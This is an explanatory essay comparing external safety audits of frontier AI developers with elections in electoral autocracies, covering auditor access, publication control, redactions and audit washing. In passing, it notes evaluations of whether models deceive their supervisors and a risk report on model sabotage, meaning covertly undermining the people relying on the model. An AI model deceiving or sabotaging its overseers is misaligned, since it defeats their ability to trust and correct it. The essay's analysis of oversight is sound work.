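# External safety audits of AI developers compared with elections in electoral autocracies

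## What electoral autocracies and external AI audits are

An electoral autocracy is a country that holds multiparty elections but falls short of democracy because the ruler or ruling party manipulates them. An external AI audit is an assessment of an AI developer's models or safety practices by people the developer does not employ. The term covers evaluations and reviews as well as formal audits. Elections and audits both exist to hold the powerful to account, but those being held to account may control much of the procedure. A ruling party may choose the election commission, redraw constituencies and dominate the television news. A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI) may decide what an auditor can see, examine and publish.

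Political scientists have studied unfair elections for decades and have a good deal of evidence about their effects, while external audits of frontier AI developers are only a few years old. Judging how far the research on elections can predict the effects of audits requires a clear understanding of both.

### Elections that are real but unfair

After the Cold War, single-party and military dictatorships collapsed across much of Africa, Asia and the former communist world, and multiparty elections spread. Many of the new governments then used the state against their opponents. Scholars at first tended to describe these countries as flawed or unfinished democracies. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way thought this misleading, since most of the countries were not moving toward democracy. They named the type competitive authoritarianism in a 2002 article, *The Rise of Competitive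 Authoritarianism*, and developed the idea in a 2010 book.

In their book *Competitive Authoritarianism*, Levitsky and Way define a competitive authoritarian regime as a civilian government under which democratic institutions exist and most people regard them as the main route to power, but the incumbent (the ruler or party in office) abuses the state to gain a significant advantage. They call the competition "real but unfair". They counted 33 such regimes in 1995, more than the number of full democracies in the developing and post-communist world.

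The competition is real because the incumbent can lose. The 2002 article named four arenas in which opponents can challenge an incumbent:

- **Elections** matter most, since the opposition can win them and take office.
- **The legislature** gives even a small minority a public platform, and a larger one the means to block the executive.
- **The courts** sometimes rule against a government that puts pressure on judges without fully controlling them.
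- **The media** include independent outlets, legal though often harassed, that can expose what state television ignores.

Incumbents have some advantage in elections everywhere. They hand out jobs, spend public money in politically useful districts and get more airtime. Levitsky and Way therefore call a playing field uneven only when the incumbent widely abuses state institutions for partisan ends, the abuse systematically favours the incumbent, and it seriously handicaps the opposition's ability to organise and compete.

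They look for the tilt in three places: resources, the media and the law. Mexico's ruling party admitted to spending 13 times as much as its two main rivals combined in the 1994 election, although the voting was technically clean. In Ukraine under President Leonid Kuchma, the head of the presidential administration sent all the major television stations orders on how to cover events. Incumbents tilt the law by turning courts, tax offices or election authorities that ought to be neutral into partisan tools. In Croatia, independent newspapers had faced more than 230 government-sponsored libel suits by 1997.

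There are several reasons to treat the playing field separately from fraud and repression. Much of the tilting happens between elections, when fewer people are watching, and many of the methods violate no obvious right. If a government's business friends quietly buy a newspaper, for example, the government may not have broken any rule, whereas closing the newspaper would be an attack on press freedom. Way and Levitsky (2010), in *Why Democracy Needs a Level Playing Field*, add that an autocrat with a sufficiently skewed field can stay in power without the kind of fraud or violence that damages a country's standing abroad.

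Hungary is a recent example. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its smaller ally had governed since 2010, mostly with a two-thirds majority in parliament. When the country voted on 12 April 2026, international observers assessed the voting positively in 99 per cent of the polling stations they visited, but concluded that there was "no level playing field". Their findings appear in the *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) from ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. They found extensive misuse of public office and state resources, and noted that recent amendments had abolished campaign spending limits. They also found that pro-government media were much larger and richer than their independent rivals, and that public broadcasting was clearly biased. They saw members of the National Election Commission aligned with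 the governing parties regularly vote as a bloc. The commission refused on technical grounds to consider half of the pre-election cases, often with questionable reasoning.

The Hungarian election was still a real contest. Candidates campaigned freely, and higher bodies, up to the Constitutional Court, frequently overturned decisions that shaped the campaign. The opposition party Tisza won nearly 70 per cent of the seats and ended Orbán's 16-year rule, according to Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026). Political scientists quoted by Michigan Public had described Orbán's methods as a competitive authoritarian playbook.

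Competitive authoritarianism lies between democracy and full authoritarianism. A democracy has free elections, broad civil liberties and a reasonably level playing field, and a competitive authoritarian regime violates at least one of these. Under full authoritarianism, opponents have no workable legal route to executive power. Some fully authoritarian regimes, such as China and Saudi Arabia, do not hold national multiparty elections. Others hold them, but repression, bans on candidates or fraud leave no doubt about who will win. Levitsky and Way call these regimes hegemonic and give post–Cold War Egypt and Kazakhstan as examples. Elections in these regimes may add legitimacy, gather information or distribute favours, but they do not decide who governs.

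The most widely used count of regimes, by the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, draws the lines between regime types a little differently. The institute rates countries using the judgements of thousands of experts. Its yearly survey, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 57 electoral autocracies at the end of 2025, making them the most common type of regime in the world. About 3.8 billion people, or 46 per cent of humanity, live in one. Democracy Without Borders' summary lists the other 122 countries in the survey as 35 closed autocracies, 56 electoral democracies and 31 liberal democracies.

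V-Dem's 57 electoral autocracies include more than competitive authoritarian regimes. The category covers any country whose multiparty elections for the executive are not sufficiently free or fair, so it includes Egypt and Kazakhstan, which Levitsky and Way classify as façades in their book. Eight of the 57 are close enough to the category's upper boundary that they might be democracies. The count predates Orbán's defeat, so it includes Hungary.

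### Who audits frontier developers, and how

Four organisations do much of the best-known outside testing. METR, a non-profit research group in California, measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own and reviews developers' arguments about risk. Apollo Research, based in London, specialises in testing whether models deceive the people who use or supervise them. The other two are government bodies: the UK AI Security Institute, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Department of Commerce.

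*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest survey of external AI auditing and describes practice as of December 2025. Several of its authors work at METR or Apollo Research, and the lead author's own organisation promotes auditing, so they have an interest in its growth. They also know the field from the inside, which is useful because the public rarely sees the contracts. The paper reserves the word "audit" for rigorous verification of a developer's claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It concludes that frontier AI auditing by that standard "does not yet exist", and that current practice is a range of looser assessments.

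In a typical assessment, the developer and auditor sign a contract, the developer gives the auditor access to some of its systems, and the auditor runs tests. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. A propensity evaluation measures what the model tends to do, such as whether it deceives. In red-teaming, testers try to get past the model's safeguards as an attacker would. The results may appear in the auditor's own report or in a few lines of the system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a new model. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards describe these assessments inconsistently. Some omit the methods, and some do not name the outside evaluators.

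An auditor can also examine the developer's reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the developers, distinguishes checking a developer's own assessment from testing its safety claims by independent methods. Checking an assessment might mean repeating the developer's experiments or looking for gaps in its argument. METR did something like this when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic. A risk report is a developer's written case about how dangerous its models are, and this one concerned sabotage, the possibility that a model might covertly undermine the people relying on it.

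Brundage and colleagues propose a four-level scale for how much an auditor has to take on trust, and they count the METR review among the first assessments to reach the lowest level. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues regard the top two levels as not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. So even the best audits of 2025 depended partly on the developer's honesty, and would have done so however fully the developer cooperated.

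### Five points of control

Every audit requires five decisions. The auditor, the developer or a government could make any of them, and an audit can be independent on some but not on others.

**Access** is what the auditor may see and use. Black-box access lets an auditor send a model inputs and read its outputs, much as an ordinary customer does. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings, and grey-box access falls in between. Access can also extend to the developer's internal documents, computer systems and staff. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025, while a few received early or privileged access. An embedded evaluator has the most access, as an outsider with continuing access similar to an employee's.

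**Scope** is the set of questions, models and dates that an audit covers, and it can greatly change the findings. If the observers in Hungary had looked only at polling stations, they would have reported a nearly faultless election, because almost everything they criticised happened elsewhere or in the months before. AI assessments have concentrated on models, and Brundage and colleagues found comparatively little attention to how companies manage risk or make decisions. Most assessments also covered a system at a single point in time, and developers frequently updated their systems without giving outsiders access to test them again.

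**Choice of auditor** matters because auditors differ in skill, method and willingness to press a point. Stephen Casper and colleagues warned in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that well-resourced companies could shape the criteria for audits, partly by selecting which auditors receive privileged information. Governments are similarly tempted to choose who observes their elections. The Brussels Times reported that ODIHR's mission went to Hungary at the invitation of the national authorities. Hungarian law did not provide for non-partisan domestic observers.

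**Publication** covers whether, when and in what form the findings reach anyone else. A developer may hold a publication veto, which lets it stop a report from appearing, or a redaction right, which lets it remove particular information first. A developer that can only redact weapons-related details cannot block a damning report, as it could with a veto. Brundage and colleagues say that developers can "substantially influence the timing, scope, and publication" of assessments that use non-public information. By comparison, ODIHR published its criticism of the Hungarian election the day after the vote.

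Elections and audits differ in what has to happen after a bad result. An incumbent who loses an election is supposed to leave office. Nobody has to act on an audit finding unless a law, a contract or the developer's own policy requires it. Developers do sometimes act. The British and American government institutes found safety problems in models before release, and the developers addressed them, though it matters a great deal whether the developers could have declined.

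A developer's control over some of these points is not in itself a sign of bad faith. Trade secrets are valuable, and a detailed account of how a model could help someone build a weapon would be dangerous to publish. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want far deeper access, accept that many details should stay confidential. Levitsky and Way's threshold is useful here because some advantages fall below it. A developer's control over an audit would cross that threshold if it seriously reduced the auditor's ability to reach an unfavourable conclusion and make it known.

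### How the two correspond

Applying research on electoral autocracies to AI audits is an inference. Political scientists developed their concepts to explain governments, and nobody has shown that their findings hold for companies under audit. No published work appears to make this comparison at length.

The nearest precedent for this comparison is David Pozen's *Authoritarian Constitutionalism in Facebookland* (2018), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Pozen, a legal scholar, was replying to another legal scholar, Kate Klonick, who had likened Facebook's system for moderating users' posts to the common law, in which judges build up rules case by case. He pointed out that common law systems have formally independent courts that issue written, precedent-setting decisions, whereas at Facebook the same people made the rules and judged the cases. He suggested that the company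 might be closer to authoritarian constitutionalism, a term he took from Alexander Somek for systems that adopt many features of constitutional democracy except democracy. The essay concerns a company's rule over its users rather than outside inspection of the company, but it shows that concepts from the study of authoritarian government can be applied to a technology firm.

For audits, the parts line up roughly as follows.

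| Electoral autocracy | External AI audit | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | Developer | The incumbent commands a state; the developer is subject to one |
| Election | Audit | An election fills an office; an audit produces findings |
| Opposition party or election observer | Auditor | An auditor does not seek the developer's place |
| Voters | The public or a government | Voters decide who wins; readers of an audit have only the powers they already held |

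The comparison in the third row is imperfect because an opposition party wants to replace the incumbent, whereas METR does not want to run OpenAI. An auditor is much more like an election observer, an outside body that reports on whether the contest was fair and usually comes at the government's invitation. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Election Observation* (2022) describes genuine non-partisan observation as "impartial and professional" analysis of systematically gathered information. Partisan observers mostly watch for anything that might hurt their own side. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are direct competitors, have done something like partisan observation by assessing the safety of each other's systems.

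Studies of how oppositions win power do not carry over directly to audits, because an auditor cannot win power. If a developer faces consequences from an audit, someone other than the auditor has to impose them, whether a regulator, a customer, an insurer, or the developer's own staff. Research on invited election observers fits the auditor's position more closely, including work on whether their presence changes how a government behaves.

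The first row of the table probably shows the largest difference. Orbán's party could change election law and abolish spending limits. A frontier developer can lobby for laws it likes, but it does not appoint judges and cannot stop a legislature from calling a hearing. In the 2002 article's terms, the developer may tilt one arena heavily, while courts, lawmakers and journalists work in arenas it does not run. But those outsiders often depend on the audit for their facts. A legislator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous cannot inspect it personally, and may have little evidence beyond what the developer has let an auditor see and say.

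## The view that developer-controlled audits mainly lend legitimacy

An audit can reassure governments, customers and the public without changing anything the developer does. Critics can expect this of developer-controlled audits without accusing the auditors of dishonesty. A careful auditor working within the developer's limits may report accurately on a minor question, and readers may take the report as a sign that the whole company is under control.

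The political scientist Andreas Schedler explained how elections can work this way. His article "Elections Without Democracy: The Menu of Manipulation" (2002) describes a democratic election as a chain of seven conditions. A gross violation of any one cancels the other six, which he compared to multiplication by zero. By this logic, a ruler needs to break only one condition to make an election undemocratic, and can leave the other six intact for visitors to see.

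### The seven links

The first requirement in the chain is that an election decides who holds power. Some rulers let voters fill only minor posts. Others take whole subjects out of elected officials' hands, as the military did in Chile after Pinochet. A developer can similarly limit an audit by choosing its questions. It might invite tests of a finished model but exclude questions about how it trained the model, how its own staff use it, or whether it should release it. But an audit confers no power, so this requirement, read literally, would disqualify every voluntary audit.

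In a democratic election, citizens must also be free to put forward parties and candidates. Presidents in Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya and Zambia used nationality clauses tailored to keep their most serious rivals from running. Schedler refused to call an election democratic if voters choose from a "narrow menu of state-licensed options", and the same complaint can be made about an auditor picked by the developer. But no company could let everyone who wanted to inspect its most valuable secrets do so. Somebody has to select the auditors, so the complaint is about the developer being the one to do it.

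The third condition, that voters can learn about their choices from independent sources, has the closest parallel in audits. Without such sources, Schedler wrote, the vote is little more than "the echo of structurally induced ignorance". An auditor who depends on the developer for facts is in a similar position to these voters. In September 2026 METR made a preliminary assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, could do AI research. METR (2026) relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access.

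The fourth condition, equal voting rights, has no real counterpart in audits. Rulers can shrink the electorate by deleting names from the voter rolls, but nobody expects an audit to poll the population. The people a model might harm rarely have a say in what an auditor tests. This may be unfair to them, but it does not stop the auditor from learning about the model.

Voters also need protection from threats and bribes. An auditor who hopes to be invited back, or who has financial or social ties to the company, faces milder pressure. So do employees who answer an auditor's questions, if their managers can learn what they said. A secret ballot protects voters by hiding their choice, but auditors can't be protected in the same way because they have to stand behind their judgements in public.

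The sixth condition is an honest count in which every vote weighs the same. In Mexico, a "governability clause" let the ruling party keep its legislative majority with little more than a third of the vote. The counterpart in an audit is a published report that conveys what the auditor found. Anthropic could review and edit the summary on Mythos 5.1 before METR signed off the final text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two months later, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions. Readers could not check much of the reasoning behind those conclusions, but this is less serious than a rigged count, which changes the result.

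Last, the winners must be able to take office and govern. They cannot if generals supervise the elected government or a coup removes it. An audit fails similarly when the developer can carry on unchanged after an unfavourable finding.

The multiplication-by-zero rule, under which one broken link voids the whole chain, seems too strong for audits. Applied strictly, it would make almost every audit of a frontier developer so far worthless. An election produces a single decision, which one fraudulent count can ruin, but an audit can produce a fact that stays true even if the rest of the audit went badly. If an auditor with ten days of access catches a model lying, the model lied, regardless of what the auditor never saw. The rule does apply fully when someone cites an audit as evidence that a model or a company is safe, because the danger could lie in whatever the developer kept from the auditor.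 The sceptics' case is therefore much stronger against favourable audits than against critical ones.

Schedler also asked whether rulers swap one method for another. Mexico's ruling party met pressure for democracy in the early 1980s with fraud. As reforms made vote counting cleaner, it relied more on state money and the media. When access to money and media became fairer too, local bosses turned to intimidation and vote buying, mostly without effect. He did not know whether other countries would follow the same sequence, but in *Authoritarianism's Last Line of Defense* (2010) he claimed more broadly that rulers who concede the forms of democracy always compensate by controlling the substance. If developers behave this way, they might grant auditors a new right to publish while narrowing the questions auditors can investigate, and anyone who tracked only publication would mistake this for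 progress.

### What an incumbent gains

Elections carry some risk even for a ruler who controls them, so the ruler must expect something in return. Schedler argued that rulers hope to gain legitimacy at home and abroad.

Foreign governments often reward a country for holding an election and pay less attention to how it went. In *How to Rig an Election*, Nic Cheeseman and Brian Klaas report that Western observers raised the problem of fraud in only 20 per cent of elections, and that donors stopped aid after about 6 per cent. They conclude that autocratic regimes are more likely to survive if they hold elections and rig them than if they hold none. The Valley News reviewer called the argument provocative but wanted a comprehensive list of the regimes that had prolonged their rule this way. Rulers who already feel secure may also be more willing to risk an election, so the elections may not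 be what keeps them in power.

At home, a big win shows that the public backs the regime. Masaaki Higashijima adds in *The Dictator's Dilemma at the Ballot Box* (2022) that a dictator learns from the results where support is weak, and that opposition parties often divide over whether to take part.

Governments often cheat blatantly in elections they could not lose. In *Why Governments and Parties Manipulate Elections* (2013), Alberto Simpser argues that such cheating makes the government look strong, which affects how citizens, officials, unions and businesspeople behave, and discourages later challenges.

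Governments, investors and large customers are roughly a developer's foreign audience, and users and employees are its domestic one. Few of them can inspect the company themselves, so inviting a respected auditor may reassure them before the auditor has found anything. The invitation may also divide the company's critics if some accept it and others denounce it.

Simpser's argument applies less well to audits. A government can gain from cheating openly because being feared helps it, whereas a developer that openly stage-managed an audit would mostly look as though it had something to hide. The nearest equivalent is probably a long run of favourable assessments that persuades legislators that pressing for more is pointless.

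### The charge against AI developers

The suspicion that companies use weak inspections to improve their reputations, a practice often called audit washing, is older than frontier AI auditing. It is one of several similar complaints. In 2018, amid scandals and talk of regulation, AI companies steered discussion toward voluntary ethical principles, and by 2019 researchers were using the word "fairwashing" for making a model look fairer than it might be. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge recount this history and argue that companies now use AI safety work in much the same way.

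Yew and Judge argue that companies say evaluations are rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, usually of the form "if a model reaches this level of capability, we will add these safeguards". The same companies also say the science of evaluation is too young to support binding rules. In Yew and Judge's account, this second claim justifies more research, which makes the evaluations look more rigorous, and the voluntary promises then seem sufficient. Outside evaluators and government institutes add to this impression. Yew and Judge note that the British institute often does not disclose its results or whether companies acted on them.

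Yew and Judge quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2024 that the "nascency" of evaluation science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". He was writing about SB 1047, a proposed California law on AI safety. OpenAI had used similar language in a 2023 response to a request for comment. These statements show companies arguing against early or detailed rules, but they are weak evidence that the companies used the state of the science as a pretext, because the field was in fact young. Yew and Judge think a safety tool can work and still help a company keep regulators away.

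The writer SE Gyges made a blunter attack in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026). Amodei had just proposed that every frontier company take in embedded evaluators from groups such as METR. He committed Anthropic to doing so at once and compared the arrangement to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. SE Gyges replied that METR was too close to Anthropic, socially and financially, to be independent. SE Gyges also argued that METR was far too small, since it had about 35 employees, only a fraction of whom evaluated models, while Anthropic had thousands, and that Anthropic could remove the evaluators whenever it liked, whereas a bank cannot dismiss a government supervisor.

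Gyges considered the auditors' closeness to Anthropic the most serious of these problems and their revocable authority the least. For the legitimacy view, that order should probably be reversed, because Anthropic could still remove a larger group of auditors it had no ties to whenever it wanted. The objection that METR's team is too small is right if its job is to watch everything, but a small team can examine one well-chosen risk. Gyges also called the comparison with bank supervision a malicious lie intended to sabotage regulation. The comparison may well be poor, but that is weak evidence of Amodei's intent.

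METR once tried to discourage people from seeing it as a watchdog. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, written in response to confusion on the subject, explained that METR's early work on Claude and on OpenAI's GPT-4 had been informal pilots, that nobody should consider it to have audited either model, and that it had not meant to claim it was providing meaningful oversight. Outsiders had begun to treat the pilots as more than tests, regardless of what METR intended.

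### When the façade produces bad news

Some audits embarrass the company, which should never happen if audits are only for show. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Sceptics can cite research on propaganda to argue that an audit may criticise a developer and still mainly lend it legitimacy. In Gitmez and Sonin's (2024) mathematical model, heavier manipulation of information makes an autocrat's propaganda more intense but less credible. Higashijima describes a similar dilemma in elections, where more manipulation makes a big win more certain but less convincing. Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter argue in *A Theory of Autocratic Propaganda* (2023) that when elections put real pressure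 on autocrats, their propaganda has to admit bad news and policy failures to be believed, which the Carters call "honest propaganda". A developer seeking legitimacy would likewise tolerate some criticism, since a few unfavourable paragraphs may do more for its reputation than further praise.

If this reply is used carelessly, no audit report could count against the view. A favourable report would be taken as a sign that audits lend the developer legitimacy, and a critical report as a sign that they do so even more effectively.

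The Carters' evidence also supports the sceptics less than it first appears to, because they found that the candour of propaganda depends on how constrained the ruler is. In Gabon, President Omar Bongo's propaganda changed as their theory predicts after he had to concede democratic reforms at the end of the Cold War. They saw no such change in China. If developers are like Bongo, an audit that contains real criticism is a sign that the developer needs outsiders to believe it. Outsiders who can withhold their belief have some power to demand better terms, so the criticism would imply that the developer is somewhat constrained, even if the audit is propaganda.

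Sceptics can make their view testable by naming in advance the findings that a developer would not allow if the audit were only for show. They can reasonably judge this by how much a finding would harm the developer. A disagreement about a warning threshold does little harm if the company carries on as before. A finding that forced it to delay a profitable model or withdraw an earlier assurance would do much more, so a developer interested only in appearances would probably try to suppress it.

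### What the sceptics should expect to see

If the sceptics are right, the most damaging findings will stay unpublished. This is hard to check because a suppressed finding may leave no trace, but some agreements let the auditor disclose that material was withheld. When METR assessed Anthropic's research, it had the right to reveal whether the company had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic said those redactions were aimed at confidential information that could speed up other developers. A single case cannot settle the matter, but a pattern across many audits might. It would support the sceptics if the redactions mostly covered embarrassing facts of no use to a competitor or an attacker.

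People who hold this view should also expect access to widen only where the developer gives up little. A developer gives up little by letting an auditor use a model or interview staff the developer has chosen. Records of how it trained the model are more sensitive, and it would give up even more by granting the auditor a say over whether to release the model. Amodei's promise is a useful test because it covers training as well as finished models, and gives the embedded evaluators the job of reporting incidents. If Anthropic kept the evaluators on after several embarrassing reports, when it could easily have ended the arrangement, a desire for legitimacy alone would not explain that decision very well.

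A third expectation is that developers will cite audits as a reason against binding rules. The statements that Yew and Judge collected only partly fit this. Amodei and OpenAI argued that evaluation was too immature to support detailed legislation, which is almost the opposite of arguing that audits make legislation unnecessary. Companies could move from the first argument to the second as the methods improve, and a sceptic would predict that they will. But a developer whose audits worked well would also have reason to mention them when a legislature proposed new rules. A more revealing test is whether the developer would accept a law that made those audits compulsory.

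## The view that unfair oversight can still defeat the party it oversees

Rulers who tilt elections in their own favour sometimes lose anyway. Drawing on this fact, people who are hopeful about external audits can accept most of the sceptics' complaints about access, scope and publication and still think a developer takes a real risk when it lets capable outsiders in, because it can't be sure what they will find or what others will do about it.

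### The incumbent's dilemma

Levitsky and Way point out that officials in a competitive authoritarian regime, unlike those under full authoritarianism, cannot relax before an election. A government that is popular or has weak opponents can still win without doing anything outrageous, but an incumbent who loses public support runs into trouble.

An unpopular incumbent can steal the election or close parliament, but people at home and abroad see the challenge to its rule as legitimate, so open repression risks isolation and unrest. If it follows the rules instead, it may lose power. Levitsky and Way name eleven countries where this choice led to a crisis between 1993 and 2008, including Malaysia, Peru, Ukraine and Zimbabwe.

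Incumbents can misjudge the consequences of cheating. Eduard Shevardnadze, Georgia's president, once said that Westerners would make a fuss about electoral fraud for a few days and then calm down. He resigned in 2003 amid protests over a parliamentary election.

A developer with auditors on its premises faces a milder version of the dilemma. If they find something damaging, it can suppress the finding and risk exposure by an auditor, an employee or a journalist, or it can let the finding out and accept the consequences. But suppression harms the developer only if somebody notices it. A government cannot quietly cancel an election the whole country expects, whereas a developer that doesn't renew an audit contract may attract little attention. The dilemma is therefore strongest for audits that a developer has publicly promised. Amodei has committed to hosting embedded evaluators, for example,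 and Anthropic would find it awkward to go back on that.

### What became of the 35 regimes

For their 2010 book, Levitsky and Way recorded what had happened by the end of 2008 to all 35 regimes that were or became competitive authoritarian between 1990 and 1995.

| Outcome by 2008 | Regimes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The country democratised | 15 | Croatia, Ghana, Mexico, Serbia, Taiwan |
| The incumbent fell, but the successors did not govern democratically | 10 | Albania, Georgia, Kenya, Zambia |
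| The incumbent or a chosen successor stayed in power | 10 | Botswana, Malaysia, Russia, Zimbabwe |

Incumbents lost power at least once in 25 of the 35 countries, including all 15 that democratised, though not always at the ballot box. That is a high figure given that the incumbents had rigged the elections in their own favour. In ten of those countries, however, the winners inherited politicised state institutions and used them against their opponents. An audit could have similarly limited success if it forced a developer to delay one model but left the developer in full control of the next audit.

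Levitsky and Way (2020), in *The New Competitive Authoritarianism*, again counted 15 democracies among the 35 countries at the end of 2019, but five other countries had replaced five of the original 15. One of the new democracies was Malaysia, whose competitive authoritarian regime dated from 1957 and had looked stable in 2008. Of the remaining 20 countries, ten had been competitive authoritarian throughout, four had become fully authoritarian, and six had democratised and then regressed.

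These figures can't show that the elections caused the incumbents to fall, because Levitsky and Way had no comparison group of dictatorships without competitive elections. Brownlee (2009) compared a wider set of 158 regimes between 1975 and 2004, and found that competitive authoritarian regimes were no more likely than others to lose power. When they did lose power, however, an electoral democracy was more likely to follow.

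Brownlee's result weakens the hopeful view but doesn't refute it. By analogy, audits might not make a crisis at a developer more likely. But if a leak or an accident caused one, some outsiders would already know the company's systems and could say what needed to change.

### Linkage, organisational power and leverage

Levitsky and Way explain the different outcomes with three causes, which they apply in order.

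The first is **linkage**, the density of a country's ties to the United States and the European Union, including trade, investment, travel, education, and political and personal contacts. Where linkage was high, news of abuses spread quickly in the West, and Western governments were more likely to respond. More citizens also had something to lose if their country became isolated, and the opposition gained money and prestige from its foreign contacts. No authoritarian government in a high-linkage country survived through 2008, and nearly every transition led to democracy, even where conditions for it were poor, as in Guyana and Romania.

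For a developer, the counterpart is its ties to outside researchers and its staff's ties outside the company. Employees who publish, attend conferences and might want to work elsewhere have reputations to protect, and they hear what outsiders think of their employer. This complicates SE Gyges's complaint that METR is socially too close to Anthropic, since close ties can also make misconduct harder to hide. However, Western governments could put pressure on Guyana because they did not depend on it. If an auditor depends on a developer for money or status, the ties between them are more likely to protect the developer.

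Where linkage was low, as in most of Africa and the former Soviet Union, the outcome depended mainly on the incumbent's **organisational power**, meaning the reach and cohesion of the state and the ruling party. Well-organised governments in Malaysia and Zimbabwe withstood serious electoral challenges and protests. Ruling parties held together only by jobs and money were more fragile. In Kenya, Malawi, Senegal and Zambia, defections wrecked such parties during economic or succession crises. Parties with a shared history of armed struggle, such as Frelimo in Mozambique, survived severe economic crises intact.

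In Zambia, Kenya, Georgia and Ukraine, former officials who had defected from the government only weeks or months earlier also supplied much of the money and organisation behind successful opposition challenges. Members of a weak ruling party can restrain a leader even without joining the opposition. In late 2018 Ukraine's president, Petro Poroshenko, declared martial law in a form that would have postponed the coming election. Levitsky and Way report that resistance, some of it from his own allies, made him change the declaration. He then lost the election badly to Volodymyr Zelensky.

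The equivalent in a company is cohesion among managers, staff and directors. An outsider's finding is far more dangerous to a developer if its own engineers confirm it or resign over it. Belief in the company's mission might bind staff together, as armed struggle bound Frelimo's members, but it might also make them quicker to leave if they decided the company had abandoned it. It is unclear from the research on parties which is more likely.

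**Leverage**, a government's vulnerability to Western pressure, was often decisive where linkage and organisational power were both low. Fairly weak regimes survived in Russia, which was too important for the West to push hard, and in Cameroon and Gabon, which had other foreign backers. Weak governments without these protections were more likely to fall.

A developer is similarly exposed if it depends on governments, large customers or investors who care about safety, but less so if another investor would replace one who left over a bad audit.

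Leverage also requires someone willing to use it. Fidesz belonged to the European People's Party, and its votes helped the group remain the dominant conservative bloc in the European Parliament. The bloc's members shielded Orbán, and the EU took little punitive action against his government between 2010 and 2018. A government that relied on a developer's models might protect the developer for similar reasons.

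Levitsky and Way concede that their theory fails to predict some cases, including democratisation in Benin, Ghana and Ukraine. They also limit their claim about linkage to periods of Western dominance, and by 2020 they thought Western pressure had weakened considerably. If the parallel holds, audits would constrain a developer less whenever outsiders stopped caring about the results.

### How opponents come to act together

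Opponents' choices also affect the outcome. In *Liberalizing Electoral Outcomes in Competitive Authoritarian Regimes*, Howard and Roessler (2006) used a statistical comparison of countries and a case study of Kenya to find out when an unfair election leads to a noticeably less authoritarian government. Their main finding was that it mattered whether opposition leaders formed a coalition that could credibly challenge the ruling party.

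Levitsky and Way attribute opposition victories more to weak incumbents than to clever opponents, and Kenya's 2002 election fits both explanations. The opposition leader Raila Odinga had brought his party into partnership with President Daniel arap Moi's government in exchange for police protection and patronage. He organised dissent from inside and then led a mass defection in 2002. Moi had chosen a loyal but weak candidate to succeed him, and the ruling party lost. The coalition succeeded partly because the government was breaking up.

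Other research supports the case for coalitions but adds conditions. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, studied elections over the previous decade in which an incumbent had made the contest unfair, and found support for the view that a broad coalition gives the opposition its best chance. Donno (2013), in *Elections and Democratization in Authoritarian Regimes*, uses data from 1990 to 2007 to argue that elections in competitive authoritarian regimes are more likely to bring democracy than elections in more closed regimes, but only when people at home or abroad actively press the government. Her two examples of pressure are opposition coalitions and conditions that foreign powers attach to aid or membership.

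Auditors could form something like a coalition by agreeing on minimum terms, such as the right to publish. A developer can pass over one auditor that insists on this right and hire another that doesn't, but if every respected auditor insists, the developer has to accept the terms or go without a credible audit.

Coalitions need a moment to act, and a stolen election can provide one, according to an argument associated with the political scientists Joshua Tucker and James Fearon. Many people may dislike a government but be afraid to protest alone. Everyday abuses rarely bring everyone out at once because they hit people at different times and places. A stolen election wrongs millions of people on the same day, and each of them knows that the others have noticed. Protest then becomes safer for each person because more people are likely to join.

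Serbia in 2000 shows how this can work. In the 1990s President Slobodan Milošević had drawn several opposition parties into alliances with patronage, then used the alliances to discredit them and split the opposition. Vojislav Koštunica became the strongest challenger in 2000 partly because he had never cooperated with Milošević. Fraud accounted for roughly 10 per cent of the vote, which was enough to change the result but too little to make voting pointless.

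The opposition had counted the votes itself. Pop-Eleches and Robertson report in *Information, Elections, and Political Change* that key members of the elite began to desert Milošević only after the opposition presented its figures. The organisers had also prepared to fight back if the security forces attacked. Milošević fell and later went to prison. Levitsky and Way class Serbia as a democracy by 2008, although it was competitive authoritarian again by 2019.

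The separate count mattered because it gave everyone the same evidence at the same time. An audit finding could do the same for a regulator, a customer and an employee who each privately doubted a developer. But few people read audit reports, and a cautious judgement about a risk threshold will not cause street protests. The closest equivalent to a stolen election would probably be an auditor's announcement that the developer had suppressed a finding. METR's right to disclose Anthropic's redactions is therefore more valuable than it looks, even if METR rarely has reason to complain.

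Koštunica gained credibility by refusing to cooperate, whereas Odinga used his time in government to organise a revolt, so it is unclear whether auditors should accept poor terms. Cooperation helped Odinga because he could take a large group with him when he left, but an auditor who leaves a company may take only what a confidentiality agreement allows.

### When a challenge backfires

Samet (2025) found in *When You Come at the King* that coalitions help oppositions do better, but that near-victories can provoke the government into repression and rule changes that make later elections less competitive.

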